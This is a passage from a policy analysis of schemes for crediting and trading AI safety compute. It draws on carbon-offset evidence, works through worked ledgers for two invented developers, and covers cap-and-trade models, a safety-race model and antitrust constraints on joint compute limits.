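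The rule also has to prevent hours from going unreported. Dean and Larsen name external compute as one of the loopholes that worry them most, and want developers to state explicitly in their disclosures that they aren't exploiting it. If Birch did capabilities R&D on rented chips and neither company reported it, the total would be too low, which is a worse error than double counting when the total is used to enforce a limit.

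Next, Alder donates 40,000 hours to an outside safety group, which uses them to test Birch's models. Both companies report the tests. Alder should count the hours, since the AI Futures Project's safety floor allows such donations, but only once the group has used them. The group and Birch should count none. If the group pays part of the price, Alder should count only the part it gave away, so a 30% discount on 40,000 hours counts as a donation of 12,000 hours.

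The companies also run a joint project that takes 60,000 hours, 45,000 from Alder and 15,000 from Birch, and each reports all 60,000. Each should count only the hours it supplied. They could agree in writing on a different split, for example because Birch contributed most of the researchers, as long as the two parts add up to 60,000.

Alder then spends 30,000 hours developing a way to detect deception in models, and publishes it. Birch spends 5,000 hours adapting the method and reports 35,000, arguing that it would otherwise have had to do all the work itself. Each developer should count only the hours it ran. This gives Alder no extra credit for publishing, even if ten competitors adopt the method. A scheme could award a separate bonus for publishing, but it shouldn't record the bonus as hours.

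Finally, Alder uses 20,000 hours to answer customers and later trains a model on the conversations. It reports the hours twice, once as serving customers and once as R&D. Dean and Larsen have a separate category for such traffic, which also covers conversations that the developer paraphrases before training on them. The hours should move to the R&D total of whichever company trains on the output. If Alder trains in June on conversations from March, it has to correct its March report.

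The ledger gives all five cases in thousands of H100e-hours:

| Case | Alder reports | Birch reports | Total reported | Hours run | Alder under the rule | Birch under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Donated compute | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Joint research | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Reused method | 30 | 35 | 65 | 35 | 30 | 5 |
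| Traffic used for training | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 270 | 235 | 505 | 255 | 135 | 120 |

The companies report almost twice as many hours as the chips ran. Separate audits of each company would miss some of this double counting, because both companies' records for the rented chips are accurate. Alder's chips ran for 100,000 hours, and Birch's jobs used those hours. An auditor has to compare the two sets of records to find the overlap.

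### Registries and corresponding adjustments

A registry can give each unit a serial number and cancel the unit when its holder uses it. This prevents double use if every body that accepts units checks the same registry. The registry can also catch double issuance if each unit carries the identifier of the job it was issued for, which a VCAD log could supply.

Registries can restrict how credits are used as well as track them. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) was a United Nations programme that issued credits to projects in developing countries. Under the rules in UNFCCC (2022), countries can use some of these credits towards their first targets under the 2015 Paris Agreement. The credits have to move to a new registry, where they are labelled as emission reductions from before 2021.

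But a registry can't prevent double claiming, because the party that did the work can count it without holding a unit. The Paris Agreement deals with this through *corresponding adjustments*, in which the seller adds the reductions the buyer claims back to its own emissions total.

Suppose country A has an emissions target of 90 million tonnes and country B has one of 100 million. A emits 90 million and sells B credits for 10 million, and B emits 110 million. Without an adjustment, A reports 90 million and B reports 100 million (110 − 10). Both meet their targets, although they emitted 200 million tonnes together and the targets allow only 190 million. With the adjustment, A adds the 10 million it sold to its own emissions, reports 100 million and misses its target. To sell that many credits and still meet its target, A has to cut its emissions to 80 million.

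In Poland in 2018, more than 190 countries settled nearly all of the Paris rulebook, but not the rules for carbon markets. *Double Counting and the Paris Agreement Rulebook* (Schneider, Duan and colleagues, 2019) calls competing views on double counting a major roadblock. A group led by Brazil wanted both countries to count the same reduction, according to TerraDaily's *Double counting threatens integrity of Paris agreement*. The *Double Counting Handbook* from EDF, a US environmental group, cites analyses in which double claiming could wipe out the entire climate benefit of all the national pledges. The eventual rules still exempt countries that hosted CDM projects from making the adjustment for the old credits.

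For safety work, the adjustment has the opposite sign, so the seller subtracts the hours it sold from its own total. Suppose Alder and Birch each owe 100,000 hours. Alder does 100,000 and sells credits for 30,000 to Birch, which does only 70,000. Without an adjustment, both comply even though they did only 170,000 of the 200,000 hours they owe together. If Alder has to subtract the 30,000 it sold, it can count only 70,000, so it would need to do 130,000 hours to sell that many and still comply.

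The adjustment can miss credits from outside the period an obligation covers. If Alder's obligation covered only one week in July, as Anthropic's 6% estimate does, Alder could sell credits from the other 51 weeks without subtracting anything. The same problem arises when a country has a target for a single year. UNFCCC (2021), a draft decision on the Paris rules, calls for guidance on averaging and on measuring how far each year's trade differs from the average.

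### Work that would have happened anyway

Even if Alder and Birch corrected their ledger so that every hour appeared exactly once, the credits might not produce any extra safety work. Work has *additionality* if the developer would not have done it without the scheme. This is separate from double counting, because a developer can count additional work twice or count work once that it had always planned to do. Comparing records can reveal double counting, but nobody can tell from records what would have happened without the scheme.

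OpenAI made its 2023 compute pledge before any crediting scheme existed, so work that fulfils the pledge is not additional in the strict sense. But if promised work cannot earn credit, developers that expect a scheme will avoid making promises. Salzman and Weisbach object to a similar feature of carbon standards in *The Additionality Double Standard*. If a project qualifies more easily where no law requires it, the additionality test encourages governments not to regulate.

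One of the main tests that carbon programmes use for additionality would work badly for AI safety. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a project passed this test if it reached a benchmark financial return only with revenue from credits. Most safety research earns no direct revenue, so almost all of it would fall short of the benchmark without credits, including research that developers already do. The test would therefore exclude very little.

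Another common test is whether a project goes beyond normal practice in its industry. In one version, from the carbon standard Verra, an activity counts as uncommon if its adoption is no more than 5% of the maximum potential. Among ten leading AI developers, a single adopter would be 10%, which is already over that limit.

### Baselines

A scheme can avoid testing each project by setting a *baseline*, the amount of work it assumes a developer would have done anyway, and issuing credits only for work beyond it. ARI's proposed 25% tax credit sets the baseline at the developer's qualifying spending in the previous year, which the developer has to exceed to earn the credit. The memo doesn't make clear whether the credit then applies to all the developer's qualifying spending or only to the increase. The table shows both readings, in millions of dollars.

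| Developer | Last year | This year | Credit on all spending | Credit on the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already spends heavily | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Spends heavily and adds a little | 100 | 101 | 25.25 | 0.25 |
| Starts late | 10 | 40 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Alternates between low and high years | 50 | 150 | 37.5 | 25 |

On either reading, a developer that holds its spending at $100 million earns no credit, while one that goes from $10 million to $40 million earns at least $7.5 million. The developer that alternates also averages $100 million a year but gets a credit every second year for shifting spending from one year to another.

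The baseline can also weaken the incentive for a developer whose spending is growing. Suppose a 25% credit applies only to the increase in spending. An extra $1 million this year earns $250,000, but it also raises next year's baseline by $1 million, which reduces next year's credit by $250,000. At 5% interest, the developer gains about $12,000, so the 25% subsidy is worth only 1.2%. If its spending is below the baseline this year, the extra $1 million earns nothing now and may still reduce next year's credit, so the developer would do better to wait.

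The United States tried something similar with its tax credit for research and development, which once paid 25% of a company's spending above a baseline specific to that company. Salzman and Weisbach note that many critics attacked the credit as complex and said it often discouraged investment.

A baseline in chip-hours has the opposite weakness, because compute is growing. Suppose a developer's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the world's stock, from 100 million to 260 million H100e-hours. If the developer kept safety at 4% of its compute, its safety work would rise from 4 million hours to 10.4 million, and it could claim credits for the extra 6.4 million without giving safety higher priority. Measuring the baseline as a share of compute would avoid this.

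An industry-wide baseline would stop penalising developers that started early. But if the baseline were 5% of compute, a developer already at 8% would earn credits for three percentage points without changing anything, and a developer at 2% might not bother to take part. California's forest offsets also gave credits for what owners were already doing. The programme often set a project's baseline at the regional average for carbon per hectare in that type of forest. According to a study that Probst and colleagues review, the owners who joined had already been logging less than average for decades, so they could earn credits without changing how they managed their land.

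Every baseline thus has to trade fairness to early movers against additionality.

### How carbon offsets performed

Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, studied 1,346 Indian wind farms built between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 were registered for CDM credits. They looked for registered farms that were clearly better investments than farms built without credits, rather than trying to estimate each farm's profits.

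A wind farm registered for credits counted as blatantly non-additional if an unregistered farm built in the same state and year was no larger, no windier and no closer to the grid. In 2011, for example, a 91.8-megawatt registered farm opened at Jangi in Gujarat. A developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away that year without credits, on a less windy site three miles further from the nearest substation. The larger farm was surely worth building without credits if the smaller one was.

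By this test, 257 of the 476 registered farms would have gone ahead anyway. They received 52% of the credits that the CDM approved for Indian wind power. If buyers used all of those credits to emit more, global emissions rose by 28 million tonnes. A lottery would have given such farms fewer credits.

The inference fails if the unregistered farms had some hidden advantage. Calel and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within the same village, the same turbine manufacturer and the same type of developer, and the result held. The test detects only the obvious cases, so 52% is a minimum. In theory, the remaining farms could have made up for the wasted credits, but only if they cut emissions by 2.12 tonnes for each credit they received.

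The result is so damaging because the CDM was well placed to succeed in India. Earlier studies had expected it to finance many extra wind farms there, and three separate bodies checked each application. Calel and colleagues think that the Indian authorities favoured large projects in good locations because these did most for the country's development goals, and that the UN board had limited ability to reject them. Officials who approve AI safety projects could make the same mistake if they favour the most impressive proposals, which developers may have the most reason to pursue anyway.

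Probst and colleagues looked at more kinds of project. They combined 14 studies covering 2,346 projects and 972 million credits, and estimated that only about 16% of the credits represented real reductions.

| Type of project | Credits that represented real reductions | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% | Plants produced more gas in order to destroy it |
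| Preventing deforestation | 25% | Unrealistic forecasts of how much forest would disappear |
| Destroying SF6, another waste gas | 16% | Plants produced far more gas once they could earn credits |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Inflated estimates of stove use and fuel savings |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction | Supported farms were no less viable than unsupported ones |
| Forest management in the United States | No significant reduction | Owners who already logged little joined |

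The 16% figure is a rough estimate. The credits studied make up about a fifth of those issued worldwide, and they come only from projects that researchers had evaluated rigorously. Where a study found no statistically significant effect, Probst and colleagues counted the reduction as zero, although a small effect could have gone undetected. Two research teams that examined the same 26 deforestation projects put the share of credits backed by real reductions at 10.5% and 18.5%. Even by the higher estimate, more than four-fifths of those credits represented no reduction in emissions.

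Among the cookstove methods, the one that metered stove or fuel use directly had the lowest risk of issuing too many credits. The others relied partly on surveys, in which people may give the answers they think are expected.

### Do offsets face a double standard?

Salzman and Weisbach argue that the demand for additionality is inconsistent. Any subsidy can pay for something that would have happened anyway, yet governments rarely require recipients to prove otherwise. A US tax credit has helped finance about 3 million homes for low-income tenants since 1986. Some of those homes would have existed without it, but builders don't have to estimate how many. Medicare, which costs about $1.2 trillion a year, insures many older people who could have paid for their own coverage.

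They think the difference is mostly one of framing. People see the buyer of a worthless offset as a polluter who has broken a promise, but see a poorly targeted housing subsidy as merely inefficient. In both cases, society gets less of what it paid for. They still think carbon markets should consider additionality, because otherwise the owner of almost any forest could claim credits. But they recommend simpler indicators instead of case-by-case proof, such as limiting forest credits to regions where deforestation is a serious risk.

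Calel and colleagues give the best reason to treat offsets more strictly. A wasted subsidy costs money, but a worthless offset also allows someone to pollute more. In Salzman and Weisbach's own example, if a programme caps emissions at 100 tonnes and accepts five worthless offsets, polluters emit 105 tonnes, five more than if the programme had accepted no offsets. A wasted housing credit may leave a family without a home, but that family would have had no home without the programme either.

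The same distinction applies to AI. If ARI's tax credit pays for research that a developer had already planned, the government loses money. If a developer earns credits for 5 million hours of safety work it had already planned and uses them to exceed a limit on capabilities R&D by the same amount, it does 5 million more hours of capabilities R&D and no additional safety work. Rough indicators of whether work was already planned may be good enough for the tax credit, but not for credits that let a developer exceed a limit.

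### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The 16% figure is not a forecast for AI safety credits. Much of the error in cookstove and waste-gas credits came from having to estimate emissions that never happened, whereas developers can log the chip-hours they actually spend on safety research. But the benefit of a safety credit is harder to know. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so a genuine carbon credit represents a known benefit, while the value of an hour of safety research varies.

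If two countries count the same tonne of emissions reductions toward their targets, the total reduction is overstated. A published safety method, like Volvo's seat belt, can help ten developers at once, so it might be right to count its benefit ten times, though the hours spent developing it should be counted only once.

Evaluating an AI scheme would be harder because there are so few developers. Calel and colleagues could compare hundreds of subsidised wind farms with hundreds of unsubsidised ones. If every leading developer joined a crediting scheme, there would be no comparison group.

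The amount of existing work that could earn credits may be much smaller for AI safety than for forest carbon. Salzman and Weisbach suggest that a test can be cruder when there is little non-additional work that could pass it. The world's forests already store an enormous amount of carbon, whereas Anthropic estimated that safety took only about 6% of its R&D compute. If a scheme used an equally narrow definition of safety, crediting all existing safety work would waste relatively few credits. A definition broad enough to include ordinary training from human feedback could make the supply of work that developers would have done anyway several times larger.

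## One standard for all: units that count the same everywhere

Chip weights, definitions of safety work and baselines all leave room for judgement. Under a common standard, one body makes those judgements before it issues a credit, so later recipients don't have to repeat them.

### From a claim to a credit

Suppose Birch, one of the two invented developers in the ledger above, claims 100,000 chip-hours of safety work. It ran 60,000 of them on H100s and 40,000 on newer chips. The issuing body would handle the claim in five steps:

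1. It fixes the unit and the weights. Here the unit is the H100e-hour, and a published table gives an hour on the newer chips a weight of 2.5.
2. It screens the claim. It removes 20,000 of the H100 hours because they went to running misuse classifiers for customers, and 10,000 of the newer-chip hours because Alder has already claimed them.
3. It issues the units. The remaining hours come to 40,000 + 2.5 × 30,000, so Birch receives 115,000 credits.
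4. It records the credits in a registry.
5. Every accepting body counts each credit as one.

All the doubt has to be settled in the second step. If an auditor thinks there is a 60% chance that a job was safety research, the body must still either issue credits for it or refuse them. Once issued, they look exactly like credits for work that nobody disputes.

### A cap and a credit programme

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of tradable permit. In a *cap-and-trade* system, a governing body issues a limited number of allowances, each permitting a certain amount of an activity. Companies can trade allowances but can't create them. In a *credit programme*, the body sets a baseline for each company. Companies that stay below their baselines earn credits for the difference, and companies that exceed theirs have to buy those credits, but nothing limits the total.

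A new developer can raise total compute use under a credit programme but not under a cap. Suppose three developers share a cap of 300 million H100e-hours of capabilities R&D. A fourth that wants 50 million has to buy allowances from them, so the total stays at 300 million. In a credit programme, each of the four might have a baseline of 100 million. If the newcomer uses 50 million and sells credits for the other 50 million, the first three can use 350 million between them. The total then rises to 400 million, even though all four developers have complied.

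A developer can always do more safety work, so credits for it have no natural limit. If a regulator lets developers use these credits to exceed a cap on capabilities R&D, each credit the regulator accepts raises the cap.

A cap also needs a rule for who gets the allowances. Bornstein and Bedi would give them away. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses Plan A, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap their total production of compute and robots. Governments auction the allowances, companies trade them freely, and the public receives the revenue as a dividend. This works much like a tax on capital but is relatively hard to evade, because companies have to pay before they build anything.

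### Bornstein and Bedi's cap on inference

The cap is meant to save energy and help smaller companies compete, not to slow the development of dangerous models. It covers only inference for consumers, because its proposers consider a limit on all FLOP too harsh on research. They expect this to be enough to cut emissions, since inference accounts for much of AI's energy use.

Each company i receives allowances according to the formula

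A_i = O_i × B × C_i

A_i is the company's allowance of power for the year. O_i is its output, which they measure as the FLOP it uses; they mention the EU's two-year rolling average as a model. B is the benchmark, the power that a reasonably efficient company needs per FLOP. C_i is an assistance factor, normally 1. The governing body can raise it, for example to reward clean energy, or lower it to punish earlier violations. If E_i is the power the company itself needs per FLOP, its allowance covers F_i = A_i / E_i FLOP.

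The figures below are invented because Bornstein and Bedi give no numerical allocation. The example uses energy per FLOP, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), rather than watts, which measure energy per second. Both companies perform 10^27 FLOP of inference a year, roughly what Bornstein and Bedi estimate for OpenAI.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Output, O | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Benchmark, B | 1.8 picojoules per FLOP | 1.8 picojoules per FLOP |
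| Assistance factor, C | 1 | 1 |
| Allowances, A | 500 gigawatt-hours | 500 gigawatt-hours |
| Own energy use, E | 1.5 picojoules per FLOP | 2.4 picojoules per FLOP |
| FLOP covered, F | 1.2 × 10^27 | 0.75 × 10^27 |

To repeat last year's inference, Alder needs 417 gigawatt-hours and can sell the other 83. Birch needs 667, so even if it buys all 83 from Alder, it must become more efficient or cut its inference by an eighth.

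The formula rewards efficiency, but it doesn't clearly cap computation. Combining the two equations gives the permitted number of FLOP, F_i = O_i × C_i × B / E_i. If every company halves its energy per FLOP (E_i) and the governing body halves the benchmark (B) to match, the permitted number of FLOP stays the same. Because O_i is recent use, a company that performs more inference this year receives more allowances later. Bornstein and Bedi expect a falling benchmark to reduce the total number of FLOP, but the total will fall only if the benchmark falls faster than companies improve.

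Their main theoretical result concerns how much inference a company would choose to run. A company that performs x FLOP suffers a loss of 1/x^k from imperfect model performance, where k is a positive constant, and pays a per FLOP for electricity, cooling and so on. Without a cap, its best choice is

x* = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

With a cap, the company can also buy or sell allowances at a price of b per FLOP. Every FLOP it performs now costs a in running costs and b in allowances that it has to buy or can no longer sell, so its best choice becomes

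x* = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is always smaller when b is positive. If k = 1 and a = 0.01, in arbitrary units, the company performs 10 units of inference without a cap and 7.07 if allowances cost 0.01, a drop of 29%.

F_i doesn't appear in the second formula, so the allocation seems to affect only who pays whom. For example, a company with allowances for 10 units uses 7.07 and sells 2.93, while one with allowances for 5 also uses 7.07 and buys 2.07.

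But this depends on a fixed price b. If every company in the example received allowances for 10 units, each would want to sell 2.93 and none would want to buy. The price would fall to zero, and they would all perform 10 units, as they did without a cap. The price can stay at 0.01 only if the average allocation is 7.07. The size of the cap therefore matters a great deal, but the theorem leaves it out by assuming that allowances are already scarce.

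In the same example, Bornstein and Bedi also find that a company gains from the system if it receives allowances for more than about 8.3 units. If companies receive an average of 7.07, some could gain at the expense of others, but the average company would be worse off, before counting any benefit from lower emissions.

The other assumptions are also strong. Running costs per FLOP are constant, allowances last only one year in the analysis, and F_i doesn't respond to what the company does, although the allocation formula ties it to recent use. The model also leaves out customers, so companies perform more inference only to improve performance, whereas a real developer's inference grows largely because more people use its products.

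A cap on consumer inference would be the wrong way to slow capabilities progress. Dean and Larsen want developers to move compute from capabilities R&D to customers, but this cap would make serving customers more expensive without limiting R&D. The trading system could cap a different activity, but the governing body would then also have to distinguish capabilities R&D from safety work. Bornstein and Bedi's version only requires separating consumer inference from everything else.

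### Why one standard is attractive

With a common unit, a reader can add up developers' safety work and compare it from year to year. Neither is possible with the figures OpenAI and Anthropic have given so far.

Trading also becomes cheaper. If ten developers each submit one claim to five accepting bodies that do their own assessments, those bodies must carry out 50 assessments in total, while a single issuing body would need to do only ten. Buyers can also choose the cheapest credit without hiring an expert to examine the research behind it.

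Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, notes that simple, interchangeable commodities are the easiest to trade, and that oil futures became possible only after the industry created standards such as Brent crude. Compute deals were still mostly bespoke when he wrote, though compute futures now rely on preset coefficients for different chips. Salmon also describes an alternative, the *combinatorial auction*, in which a buyer can offer to accept more hours on older chips at a lower price, and software finds the best match among all the bids. This could make trade cheap without making every hour identical. His sources were building such a market, so they had an interest in its success. An auction also reveals only what buyers are willing to pay, and a developer that needs credits to satisfy a regulator has no reason to pay more for better safety research.

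The third advantage is that the issuing body can fix an error in one place. If the weight of 8 for a GB300 running agents should have been 4, the body would change one line in a table. With separate rules, every accepting body would have to notice the mistake for itself. But until someone finds the error, a shared standard applies it to every account. The issuing body would also have to decide what to do about credits already issued at the old weight. Cancelling half of them would punish buyers who had relied on the standard, and honouring them would leave the false units in circulation.

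### Carbon dioxide equivalent

Climate policy has relied on a common unit since the 1990s. Governments convert tonnes of any greenhouse gas to *carbon dioxide equivalent* by multiplying them by the gas's *global warming potential*. This is the heat that a tonne of the gas traps over a chosen period, divided by the heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period.

The choice of period matters because methane breaks down after about 12 years on average, while a large part of any carbon dioxide emitted today will still be in the air centuries from now. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave methane from fossil fuels a factor of 82.5 over 20 years and 29.8 over 100. A thousand tonnes of this methane therefore count as 82,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide over the shorter period or 29,800 over the longer one. Both figures are correct but measure different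 things, as do the two weights for Nvidia's H20.

Countries agreed to compare greenhouse gases over 100 years in their official reports, and without that agreement, nobody could add up national emissions. But amounts that count as equal under this standard still have different effects. Suppose a company prevents 1,000 tonnes of methane emissions and sells the credits to another company, which emits the equivalent 29,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The trade makes the planet cooler for the first few decades. After that, the methane would have been gone anyway, but much of the carbon dioxide is still there, so the planet ends up warmer than it would have been without the trade.

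Large factors also multiply mistakes and abuse. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 originally earned 11,700 credits, so some plants made extra HFC-23 to destroy it. In an AI scheme that gave GB300s a weight of 8, each mislabelled GB300 hour would create eight false credits. Auditors should therefore spend most of their time on the chips with the highest weights.

The factors have also changed as the science improved. The Clean Development Mechanism raised methane's factor from 21 to 25 in 2013, so projects began to earn 19% more credits for the same amount of methane. Chip weights would change much faster, since a single software update can alter them.

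Carbon dioxide equivalent has stayed in use for decades despite a disputed conversion factor. This is encouraging for chip weights, but much less so for safety work. Physicists can measure how much heat methane and carbon dioxide each trap. An hour of interpretability and an hour of dangerous-capability testing produce no such common quantity, so a conversion factor between them would rest on opinion.

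### The Core Carbon Principles

A standard can avoid such factors by setting only a minimum quality for units. In 2023, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an independent governance body, published ten Core Carbon Principles for offsets. These include requirements on additionality, permanence, sound measurement and double counting. The council assesses the programme that issues the credits and the method that a type of project uses to calculate its reductions. If both pass, the credits can carry the council's label.

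In August 2024, the council denied the label to eight renewable energy methods because their tests of additionality weren't rigorous enough. Those methods covered about 236 million unused credits, roughly a third of the voluntary market. The decision fits what Calel and colleagues later found about Indian wind farms, and it saved buyers from investigating every wind farm themselves.

But the label applies to methods, and projects that use the same method can differ a lot. A developer with a good record and one with a poor record could both follow an approved procedure for counting safety work, and their credits would be equally acceptable. We also can't tell from the refusals how many of the approved credits represent real reductions. Finding out would take project-by-project studies like the one in India.

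### Units that barely pass

A pass-or-fail standard can also change which units people produce. Suppose the standard approves any credit that represents at least 0.8 tonnes of real reductions. One seller can produce credits worth a full tonne for $20 each, and another can produce credits worth 0.8 tonnes for $18. Both pass, so buyers who only need to comply choose the $18 credits, even though these cost $22.50 per tonne of real reductions, compared with $20 from the first seller. If buyers use 100 of the $18 credits to emit 100 extra tonnes, net emissions rise by 20 tonnes.

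The first seller has a reason to cut corners until its credits also represent 0.8 tonnes. Sellers at 0.7 have a reason to improve slightly or to find a more generous way of measuring. Credits therefore tend to cluster just above the line. Assessors also make mistakes, and most of the projects that pass by mistake are just below the line.

In an AI scheme, this could mean running familiar tests many times on familiar models. Such work clearly qualifies as safety research, needs few of the scarce researchers and is unlikely to go wrong. A difficult project on whether a new model hides its reasoning would earn the same credits per hour, and an auditor would be more likely to classify it as capabilities work.

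A stricter standard helps only to a point. At 0.95 tonnes, it would exclude the $18 credits, but also honest projects whose effects can't be measured that precisely. The body could issue several grades of credit instead, but buyers would then have to know which grade they were getting, and the credits would no longer be fully fungible.

### When a cap makes compute more expensive

A binding cap on compute makes compute more expensive, since developers have to buy allowances or give up the chance to sell the ones they use. This could affect how much they spend on safety even if the scheme issues no safety credits.

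Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that race to build a new AI system. Each one buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning the race, while safety lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone. For each developer,

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, and s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of safety. X_p and X_s are the compute the developer uses for performance and for safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is (this B is unrelated to Bornstein and Bedi's benchmark). The exponents α and β determine how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. A positive θ means that more capable systems are harder to make safe.

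When all developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β. This follows from returns to scale. If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, s is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). When θ > α/β, that exponent is negative, so increasing both kinds of compute by the same factor makes the system less safe, and reducing both makes it safer.

For example, if α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. Suppose a developer starts with a 90% chance of safety, and a higher price leads it to halve both kinds of compute. If θ is 1.5, its chance of safety rises to about 91.5%. If θ is 0.5, it falls to about 88.3%, because the lost safety research matters more than the lower performance. In the full model, developers can also change the split between the two kinds of compute, and the same condition determines whether safety rises or falls.

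Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the model algebraically, so they calculated the outcome for many combinations of values. The condition held each time, and they present it as a robust pattern rather than a proof. They don't estimate θ for real systems. A cap on all compute could therefore raise or lower safety, and nobody yet has the measurements to say which.

A cap that covers only capabilities R&D looks safer. In the formula for s, as long as X_s doesn't fall, cutting X_p improves safety whenever θ is positive, which is a much weaker condition than θ > α/β. But the model has a single price for both kinds of compute, so it doesn't show how competing developers would respond if only one kind became more expensive.

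The model also shows a risk in favouring particular developers. If one developer gets compute cheaply enough, its rivals can hardly compete, which leaves it free to make its system very safe. A smaller discount can do harm, even if it goes to a developer somewhat more careful than its rivals, because the rivals may cut corners to keep up. A fixed gift of tradable allowances wouldn't have quite this effect, since the developer could sell them and would still face the market price for each extra hour of compute. Allowances that grow with a developer's own use, as in Bornstein and Bedi's formula, would work more like a discount.

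In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary published under the name quevivasbien, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising and that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit are "probably much better". This is an argument for linking cheaper compute to verified safety work, though Jensen doesn't test such a link in the model.

### Competitors that agree on a limit

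If developers set the cap together, they may break the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. As the law firm Holland & Knight explains, courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal regardless of its effects. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts apply the *rule of reason* and weigh its benefits for competition against the harm. In a September essay, Amodei raised the idea of coordinated limits on training compute and acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers.

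Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as arguably ruling out any attempt to offset harm to competition with other benefits, such as safety.

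Some lawyers are more optimistic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as part of a wider collaboration. His argument seems more plausible for a pause within joint safety testing than for a standalone limit on chip-hours.

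Developers already face this risk in court. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that on 18 September 2026, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but say that the agreement is still unlawful. They can file a lawsuit without first proving that the agreement exists, and the developers will have to pay lawyers whether or not it does.

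The parts of a common standard carry different antitrust risks. Agreeing that one chip counts as 2.5 of another looks like ordinary technical standard-setting, but agreeing how many hours of capabilities R&D each company may use looks like an output restriction, and dividing allowances among competitors resembles dividing up a market. Trading could also be a problem, because a developer that buys 50 million hours of allowances in March reveals to its rivals that a large training run is coming. A registry would therefore have to keep such purchases confidential for a while.

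Companies can also turn a common minimum into a maximum by agreeing not to exceed it. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could be in a similar position if they agreed that 5% of compute was enough for safety and that none would exceed it.

### What government involvement changes

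If a legislature or regulator sets the cap, each developer complies on its own, without an agreement between competitors. This is the most secure arrangement, and US law generally allows companies to lobby for it together. Informal government approval is much weaker. In the 1940 Socony-Vacuum case, the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved. A voluntary document like the White House accord would therefore be a poor basis for a joint limit on compute, even with the president's signature.

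Congress could also exempt an agreement from antitrust law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to do this in September. But the exemption proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff covers sharing information about loss of control, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. It would not cover a limit on compute. OpenAI says its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind need no waiver, but those talks appear to be about safety cooperation, not a joint slowdown.

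Most of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance, a more modest option, to an exemption. A developer can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. That precedent would help developers share test results, but it doesn't settle whether they can coordinate the pace of development.

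Guidance also does not bind private plaintiffs, though courts may find it persuasive. There is currently no general guidance. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, and were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Officials worry that large developers would use an antitrust exemption to keep others out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share the concern.

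A cap set by the government wouldn't remove this problem, because the allocation rule can also protect incumbents. Under Bornstein and Bedi's formula, a company that has performed no inference has an output of zero, so it receives no free allowances. It would have to buy allowances from established competitors unless the regulator auctioned some or kept a reserve for newcomers.

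## Discounts applied when a unit is used

Under a common standard, the issuing body must either credit a doubtful job in full or refuse it. A discount scheme allows the issuer to record the doubt and let each accepting body decide how much the job counts.

### From a label to a counted amount

Suppose Birch reports 100,000 H100e-hours of safety work. A discount scheme would handle them in five steps:

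1. The registry checks that nobody else has claimed the hours and gives each unit a serial number.
2. It attaches a label to each unit, with the developer, the type of work, the date and the kind of evidence behind the report.
3. Birch submits the units to an accepting body.
4. The accepting body multiplies the number of units under each label by its own factor for that label.
5. The registry cancels all the units Birch submitted. If it cancelled only the part that counted, Birch could use the rest elsewhere.

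The factors here are invented:

| Label | Units submitted | Factor | Units counted |
|---|---|---|---|
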